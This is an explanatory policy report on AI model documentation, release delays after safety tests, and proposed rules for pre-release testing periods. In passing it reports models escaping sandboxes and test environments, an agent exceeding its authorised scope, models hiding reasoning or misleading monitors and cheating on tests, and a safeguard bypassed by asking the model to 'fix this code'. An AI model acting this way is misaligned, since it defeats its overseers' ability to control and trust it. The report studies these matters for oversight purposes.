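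That standard was fairly strict. The researchers looked for a specific finding about a named model, such as how often it produced harmful answers or resisted jailbreaks, and did not count general statements that a company had tested it. They also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains. If a company released a model in five sizes and published results only for the largest, the other four would count as undocumented. The percentage therefore looks worse than it would if the researchers had counted model families.

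Nine timely results in more than five years is very few. But SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies, because they name and divide their models differently, or as proof that nobody ran tests. It also gave no figure for American developers, so the study can't show whether Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

Scores like these can also give too little weight to details that identify the released model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assigns weights to 23 parts of a model's documentation, including 25% for safety evaluation and 20% for critical risks. The model's version counts for 2% and its release date for 0.5%. A company could leave out both and still score 97.5%, although a reader would then struggle to match the results to the released model.

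*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for reporting tests and warns that a high completeness score shows only that a developer filled in the document well. A careless test with a full report could score higher than a careful test described in two sentences.

### The US government stops publishing

Readers who don't trust a developer's card can look for third-party tests. In the United States, one source was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that tests new models. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

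The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that the order came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The order was to last until the administration implemented a new executive order on AI security. Companies would still submit their models, but national-security agencies would oversee the tests and keep most results secret.

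In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by 8 November. That day, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the renamed centre as having no permanent leader. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

The centre had published more than 40 evaluations, by The Standing's count. They gave the public a common basis for comparing companies, and the government paid the testers. But the centre relied partly on developers for access, testing some models under agreements with them. The loss may be greatest for Chinese models, whose developers publish few results. NIST, the centre's parent institute, says the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Outsiders can still test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them, but few have a government's staff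 or its knowledge of weapons.

Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals do the same. The centre could have left out those details and published its overall findings, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether lateness shows haste

A card may be late because the developer kept its release date and finished the writing afterwards. But lawyers may also delay a card, or a company may not care enough about it to assign anyone to write it. The US testing centre had reports to publish and stopped because officials told it to, not because it lacked time.

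A late card is, by itself, only weak evidence that a release was hurried. In an invented example, 40 of 100 releases are hurried, and half of those have late cards. Of the other 60, 30% have late cards for other reasons. That makes 38 late cards, 20 of them from hurried releases, so learning that a card is late raises the probability of a hurried release from 40% to only 53%.

The public evidence fits more than one explanation for why Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came out after the model. If Google did finish its tests before the release, the delay was in writing or approving the card, and the testers may have had all the time they needed. Google was calling the model a preview by the time it published the card, which is consistent with its policy on experimental models. But Google could have changed that policy or started writing earlier if it had wanted the card ready on release day.

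OpenAI has offered another explanation for disclosing too little, the lack of a systematic process. In September 2026 it described six cases of worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months, including invented data and hidden mistakes, and admitted that it had reported such cases less often than it should have, according to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*. The Stanford index similarly concluded that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it.

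The change between 2025 and 2026 also suggests that the delays were mainly due to companies' priorities rather than a lack of time. Google and xAI both had cards ready sooner for some later models, although competition between AI companies had hardly eased. However, this is only a handful of models, and a hurried company can meet a deadline for its card by writing a less detailed one.

Internal records could separate the explanations much better:

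| Reason for a late card | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Testers had not finished | Tests in the card that ended after the release |
| The launch left no time for writing | Finished tests, but no full draft until after the release |
| Legal review | A full draft before the release, followed by lawyers' changes |
| Secrecy | A full draft before the release, with results later removed |
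| Low priority | No assigned author, and late cards even for unhurried releases |

Without revealing anything sensitive, developers could use a card to publish the date of the final checkpoint, the dates on which each test began and ended, and a history of later changes to the document. Outsiders could then tell whether testing had continued past the release, though they would still have to trust the dates. California's frontier AI law gives government bodies a role in verifying what companies claim (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

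Comparing hurried and unhurried releases by the same developer would be the most informative way to test whether deadlines affect documentation. The US student-aid office, for example, still kept poor test records in the year it allowed more time for trials. If an AI company published its model cards equally late whether or not it had announced a release date in advance, moving the date would probably not reduce the delay.

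## AI releases postponed or restricted after testing

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each postponed or restricted a model and gave safety or security as the reason. These cases are evidence that an AI launch date doesn't always take priority over such concerns, although it seems to have done so for GPT-4o. The strength of this evidence depends on whether outsiders could see the original date, the concern and the length of the delay.

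### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI first planned to release its open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, in early summer 2025. In June, Sam Altman postponed it, writing on X that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. The company then aimed for the week of 14 July. On 11 July, Altman postponed the release again, saying that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and didn't know how long this would take. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks after the July target.

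This case is the easiest to check because both dates were public. Altman said OpenAI wanted to be careful because nobody can take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) once people have them. He didn't report a failed test.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because of its hacking ability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that Claude Fable 5, released in June, has the same abilities but strict filters on their use. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that when a user raises a sensitive subject such as bioweapons, Fable passes the conversation to an older, weaker Claude model.

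Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. The source for this is *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is sharply critical of Anthropic. The public's lack of access was evident in April, but only Anthropic could know that the wait had begun in February.

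The filters were so crude at first that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic had also planned to worsen Fable's answers to users who seemed to be developing advanced AI models, without telling them. It disclosed this plan on page 13 of the system card, and after an outcry it agreed to switch those users to the weaker model openly.

According to a timeline in *Fable #6*, by the blogger thezvi, researchers at Amazon found that they could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable by asking it to "fix this code". On 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the concern was misplaced, and the government imposed export controls the same day. Anthropic extended its filters until they refused Amazon's request more than 99% of the time, and it restored access worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. For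 a while, some routine coding requests also went to a weaker model.

Outsiders could verify this interruption better than any of the companies' own delays, because customers lost a product they had been using. But outsiders still couldn't determine whether the interruption was necessary, and Anthropic maintained that its safeguards had been robust as a whole.

### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

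OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra followed an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might reach the company's Critical level and paused some internal work. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

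OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The pause may have delayed the launch by weeks or not at all, depending on the date OpenAI had planned before August. The restriction is easier to confirm because anyone with an account can see what the model refuses.

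OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped this plan because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An agent asked to tidy a folder would exceed its scope, for example, if it opened the owner's email to find out which files matter.

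This is the strongest evidence in the group that test results can override a release date, because testing raised a specific concern when the planned launch was at most a few weeks away. British academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

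Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. If he is right, OpenAI would need new tests after retraining the model, and the delay would have to leave time to design them.

Meta's delay is harder to assess because the account of it comes from Meta itself. In September, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The claim may well be true, but he was suggesting at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves.

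### Anthropic's later start

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay that announced a delay to Anthropic's next model and disclosed a pause in releases. Press reports sometimes treated the two as a single decision. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mainly describes a delay in training.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time, at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. He said no incident had caused the delay. The delay would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

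Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of this work, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic had no new model to test, so strictly speaking it hadn't postponed a release after testing. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also gave no launch date. A later start doesn't by itself lengthen the testing window. If Anthropic privately kept its original launch date, it would have to take the six weeks out of the later stages, as happened with the 20-day overrun in the permit project. The delay helps testers only if the launch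 moves too, or if better preparation leaves them fewer faults to find.

Investors had heard about the delay five weeks earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights and other intellectual property. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But nobody outside the company saw the November date in advance, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to proceed.

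The same filing described four models that had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic responded by suspending some of its cybersecurity tests. A safety failure can therefore interrupt testing as well as a launch, and if the release date doesn't change, testers have less time to do their work.

### The release pause and Fable 5.2

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

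The press accounts give no start date for the pause and differ on whether it had ended. Rojas describes it in the past tense. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, writes as though it was still in force and adds that some launches had been delayed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes it as current but says that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months.

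If the pause was over, Fable 5.2 may have been one of the launches that slipped. In early testing, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's and said the protection was equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the pause was still in force, it either began after 9 November or applied only to more powerful models. Tech Trenches takes the latter view, describing a hold on some newer models.

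The delayed launches suggest that the pause began well before the essay, but they can't show whether it ended with Fable 5.2. Anthropic could settle both questions by publishing the pause's start date and a list of the models affected. Either way, customers could still buy everything Anthropic had released by 9 November.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Rojas says this was to allow more testing. This is closer to a postponed release than the pretraining delay is, although it was Anthropic's own staff who had to wait.

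### Delay, restriction and cancellation compared

In this table, "not stated" means that the reports cited above give no date or length.

| Model | Planned date | Reason given | Decision | Length of delay | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Week of 14 July 2025, public | More safety tests needed | Delay | About three weeks | Both dates |
| Claude Mythos | Not stated | Hacking ability | Limited access, then a filtered version | About four months, by Amodei's account | The restriction and the June release |
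| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Possible Critical cyber ability | Work paused, then strongest functions limited | Not stated | The launch and what the public version refuses |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Release shelved | Not stated | Whether the model appeared |
| Muse | Not stated | Safety and security | Delay | Not stated | Little beyond Meta's statement |
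| Anthropic's next model | Training to start in November 2026, not public | Weight security and alignment | Start moved to January | At least six weeks | The disclosure in the October filing |

Delaying a release protects everyone while the delay lasts, whereas limiting access protects fewer people but lets the developer earn some money and learn from real use in the meantime. People without permission can also get around the limits. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

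Later versions of Mythos suggest that developers can make good use of the extra time. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of the drop may be misleading, because the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Outsiders also tested Mythos 5.2 before release, including the UK's AISI, which Anthropic had left out for Mythos 5.1.

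Developers can withhold a function by filtering requests, as in Fable 5, or by not training the ability. Anthropic chose not to train Fable 5.2 in some skills that could speed up AI research, and kept it at the level of the older Opus 5.5 on these, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). A clever prompt is less likely to bring out an ability that the model never learned, but the developer also can't offer that ability to trusted customers by switching off a filter.

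The GPT-6.1 decision comes closest to a cancellation. It gives the public the most protection, but the company may still use the model internally or build the next one from it.

### Why these dates could move

No law or contract appears to have set any of these dates, so the executives had more freedom to postpone than the officials in charge of the student-aid form. The AI companies also had other models to sell. OpenAI had launched Astra 25 days before news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's customers already had Fable 5.2. The city in the permit example could also have postponed more easily if its old system had still worked well.

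Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up some of the lost time but far from all of it.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day. Even so, a company has less reason to fear announcing another delay if its share price rose after the last announcement.

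Public pressure had also grown since the Hugging Face attack. A year earlier, a delay might have looked like weakness, but by autumn 2026 it could improve a company's reputation. That makes it easier to delay a release for safety, but also more tempting to describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Model releases slip for many reasons. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point" and didn't attribute the delay to safety.

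An outsider with access to internal records could tell whether test results led a company to change a release date. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. An evaluator in that position could compare the original schedule with the new one and see which test results managers had when they changed it.

### What employees told Axios

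On 24 November, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were worried about their companies' unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported that these models were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers had found no reliable way to control them in internal tests.

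Part of the worry was about reinforcement learning, because a model that developers reward for passing tests can learn to cheat on them. The most advanced models were also reportedly hiding their reasoning or giving false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, employees were also debating whether to keep the strongest models inside the companies or offer them to a limited group of business and research users.

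OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar as saying the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

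The employees' accounts are valuable because employees can see tests that outsiders can't. The accounts came from more than two dozen people at two competing companies, so they are hard to dismiss as the views of a few unhappy individuals. But the sources were anonymous, and the published summaries don't connect their concerns to a particular launch date. The report supports the companies' claim that they are holding some models back. It also suggests that the pressure to release remains, since some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

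### Releases that should have waited

Announced delays are a biased sample, in the opposite direction from GAO's audits, because companies have a strong incentive to publicise the times they were careful. Suppose developers postpone eight models after tests raise serious concerns, and release 12 others on time despite similar concerns. If they disclose only five of these cases, all of them postponements, the public sees five cautious decisions. It would see the same five if developers had released 50 such models on time, so announced delays don't show how often models are released despite serious concerns.

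A few disputes over releases have become public anyway. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that the company broke this promise in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. The company had dropped its original promise to also define more detailed warning signs.

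If Obsolete is right, Anthropic relaxed a condition instead of postponing the release. That doesn't show that Opus 4 was unsafe. Anthropic had given it stricter protections than any earlier model, although the company wasn't certain they were needed. But TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* explained at the time that the policy was voluntary and that Anthropic itself judged whether it had complied.

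Faster development may make postponed or restricted releases more common. Anthropic warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

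## Rules and proposals that reserve time for AI testing

A law could require developers to set aside time for testing, however quickly new models arrive. So far, California and New York have set a deadline for documents but no minimum number of days for testing. Newer American proposals would reserve days for a government agency to examine a model before its release, or for people to study a model before developers use it to help build the next one.

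### Documents due by release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the AI Futures Notes blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a report before it releases such a model. The report covers the developer's tests, its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

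New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. According to the National Law Review, every developer above the computing threshold must publish a basic report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers above the revenue threshold must disclose more.

These reporting rules don't reserve any time for testing. A developer that tests a model for three days and publishes an honest account of that testing has met the deadline. A developer that is running late can either postpone the release or write a shorter report. The rules would be more effective against late documents. For example, Google's 22-day delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would break a rule like New York's, provided that an "experimental" release counted as a deployment.

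The RAISE Act could protect testing time indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers deployment decisions and outside evaluation, among other subjects. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A company that promised evaluators 20 business days in its framework and gave them four would risk a fine. The risk of a fine makes precise promises more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones.

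Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, and say it has already inspired similar rules in Illinois and New York. SB 53's supporters didn't design it mainly to slow releases.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, dated July 2025, is more specific about how long evaluators need. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes an appendix to the code that calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives the same figure, which is several times what some evaluators got for GPT-6 Astra.

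Even giving evaluators 20 business days may leave no time for repairs. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had exactly 20 business days if it kept its access until the release, which is unclear. It shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, which left OpenAI three full working days to act on them before the launch. One repair in the 28-day example took four working days.

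### Government review before release

Anthropic had campaigned for transparency laws, but Amodei has since written that such measures "are not enough". The US government has instead asked for early access to models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

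Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only two days. The order also says the scheme doesn't authorise compulsory licences or permits, so officials who found a serious fault would have to persuade the developer to wait or use some other power. They used another power ten days later, when they imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable. The White House finalised the scheme in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, CBS News reported, which made it hard for outsiders to judge.

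Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make reviews compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is now before two House committees. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

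The review would last 30 days and could be extended by 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government didn't complete the review in time.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the NSA would get roughly the time that AEF-1 recommends. The bill also handles repairs better than a simple minimum testing period would. If the NSA found a fault just before the end, like the one on day 27 of the 28-day example, it could include the fault in its recommendations, and the launch would have to wait for the repair. Someone would still need time to check that the repair worked.

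For the NSA, though, the last day of the review is itself a fixed date. If the review period starts when the developer first grants access, every day lost to a faulty connection or a missing document shortens the review, just as each late day of programming shortened the testing window for the parking permits. If the period starts only once the NSA has everything it needs, the agency can delay the start by asking for more.

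Reviewers could also face a heavy workload. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models Google released between mid-October and 18 November. If all four had needed a 30-day review, the NSA would have been examining three or four models from Google alone at the same time. Reviewers can share tests between similar models, but companies that release on similar dates will need the same skilled people in the same weeks.

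An official who was still unsure on the last day of the review could allow the model's release without conditions or write a hurried recommendation. A cautious official might well recommend a broad restriction that a longer review would have shown to be unnecessary, so a short review could hurt developers as well as the public.

### Waiting periods for use in research

Reviews before release also do not cover the period when a company's own staff are using the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that inside the company, people could misuse a model or the model could act against its developer's intentions, and that thieves could steal its weights even if nobody was using it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

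The RAISE Act covers internal use of AI models, but sets reporting deadlines by calendar quarter. Under current guidance, large developers must file a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic's staff began using a first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, months before the public got any version. If that rule had applied to Mythos, the first summary would have been due on 30 April, 65 days after staff started using the model.

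In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a new frontier model internally to improve future models, and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without it, AI could speed up AI development until people no longer understood the models they were releasing. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so the concern has some basis in current practice.

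Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for 14 days in research aimed at developing upcoming models. Safety research is exempt.

The effect of the wait's length depends on how fast AI research becomes. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however good the models are at research. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Building a new model currently takes months, so a 14-day wait will hardly slow a company down, especially as its researchers can keep working with the previous model. A wait that short would matter most if a model could design and train its successor within days.

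None of this delays a public release. Anthropic could offer a model to customers on the first day, and a rival's researchers could in principle use it for the kind of work that Anthropic's own staff had to postpone. Unless Anthropic blocks such requests, as it has begun to do, its waiting period would slow only its own work.

The rule also lets Anthropic decide when training has ended and what counts as safety research. Developers often go on adjusting a model after its main training, so they have some choice about when training "ends". Safety research also overlaps with other research. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better research assistant. A law with a 90-day wait would need definitions that an outsider could check, because the longer the wait, the more a company gains by describing its work as safety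 research.

The periods differ most in what a developer has to postpone and in what happens when time runs out:

| Rule or proposal | Days | What has to wait | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York reporting rules | None set | Release, until the developer publishes its report | The developer may release |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Nothing directly, since the period describes evaluators' time | Evaluators should have had time to finish |
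| US order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Up to 30 | Sharing the model with other trusted partners | The developer may share it |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30, plus 30 if extended | Release, or deployment after a substantial change | The developer carries out the recommendations, or may release if the review is unfinished |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 | Use in building later models | Such use may begin unless an agency extends the wait |
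| Anthropic's own rule | 14 | Use in building later models | Such use may begin |

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

No agency has yet worked under compulsory deadlines for AI reviews, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had them for new drugs since 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, which let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide nine in ten applications on time. It had six months for a priority drug and twelve months for any other. In 1997, the twelve-month limit became ten. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could lose the fees that paid its staff.

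The average FDA drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of that drop was probably due to the extra reviewers rather than the deadlines.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were less safe. In the New England Journal of Medicine, they reported severe safety problems in 14% of these drugs and 3% of other drugs. A problem counted as severe if the drug later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label.

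The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, there were few drugs approved at other times to compare them with.

Carpenter then admitted that the researchers had left out four or five black-box warnings, but he said the FDA's own records had missed some as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

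| Time of approval | Drugs | Later had a severe safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Any other time | 226 | 5% |

The corrections reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings had a large effect on the ratio. Carpenter and Throckmorton also can't have meant the same thing by "near", since 88 drugs are just 28% of the total.

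*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and larger analysis, showed that deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the monthly approval rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four. By month eight, after the deadline, it had fallen to about a twelfth of the month-six rate. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it, although the fall afterwards was less clear.

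Among 337 drugs from the years after 1992, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers under pressure spent too little time on the last steps, such as wording labels and planning how to manage risks. In a software project, those steps correspond to writing the user guide and listing known defects.

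The result might be due to the drugs themselves if reviewers approve easy ones early and argue about difficult ones until the deadline. But the drugs that took even longer should then be the riskiest, and Carpenter and colleagues included those in the comparison group. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The safety finding is still disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety was no longer robust or statistically significant. As an FDA economist, Nardinelli was defending his agency, much as Carpenter was defending his earlier research.

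Separate evidence makes the link between rushed approvals and safety problems more plausible. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) looked for surges in drug approvals that were not caused by legal deadlines. They found that regulators approve more drugs at the end of each month, before national holidays and in December. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more serious side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths.

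The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together is therefore good, but the evidence that they harm safety is only suggestive. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have less time than the FDA and would face a different penalty for missing a deadline. When the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market and the agency's fees are at risk. If the NSA missed one, the model could go on sale. That would give the NSA a stronger reason to finish on time, even if the quality of its work suffered.

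Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies that could also work for AI. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before the final decision. An AI agency could similarly hold a model for a second review if several companies submitted theirs in the same fortnight.

### A number of days or a test result

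A rule could let a developer release a model once it has met stated conditions, instead of reserving a set number of days for testing. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes testing of this kind. If researchers see signs that a model has the wrong goals, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in its fine-tuning and try again. They repeat this, with no fixed deadline, until the model appears to be well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change their plans.

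The 28-day example can show what each kind of rule does. One round of elicitation, analysis and repair took 12 days. Suppose that after each round a model has an even chance of meeting the conditions for release:

| Minimum period, with no conditions | Full rounds that fit | Models ready by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 75% |
| 60 days | 5 | 97% |
| 90 days | 7 | 99% |

A 30-day minimum would allow a quarter of the models to be released before they were ready. A 60-day minimum would prevent nearly all of these early releases, but half of the models would be ready on day 12 and would wait another 48 days unnecessarily. If release depended only on passing the conditions, the average wait would be 24 days, and no model would be released before it had passed.

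The apparent clear advantage of conditions depends on the tests giving the right result. A dangerous model might pass by luck or because it recognised the test. With a 10% chance of this in each round, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. Developers who keep repairing a model until it passes may also be training it to do well on those particular tests, as Barez warned about GPT-6.1 Astra. Conditions work best when testers have some tests that the developer hasn't used before.

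A required number of days is cruder than a condition but much easier to enforce. Anyone who knows the two dates can check whether 60 days have passed, whereas a judge would need expert help to decide whether a model's score on a virology test was low enough. People can also relax a condition without outsiders noticing, as TSB's executives did with three of their guiding principles.

The better proposals combine the two. Amodei's has a minimum wait that an agency can lengthen, and the American AI Security Act has a time limit followed by recommendations that the developer must carry out. A combined rule still needs someone with the power to say no and enough information to know when to use it, which makes another of Amodei's suggestions important. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments,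 testing, audits and embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Evaluators who already work inside the company can begin before the final checkpoint exists, so they would lose less testing time if it arrived late. They could also see whether managers had changed the conditions.

### The costs of waiting

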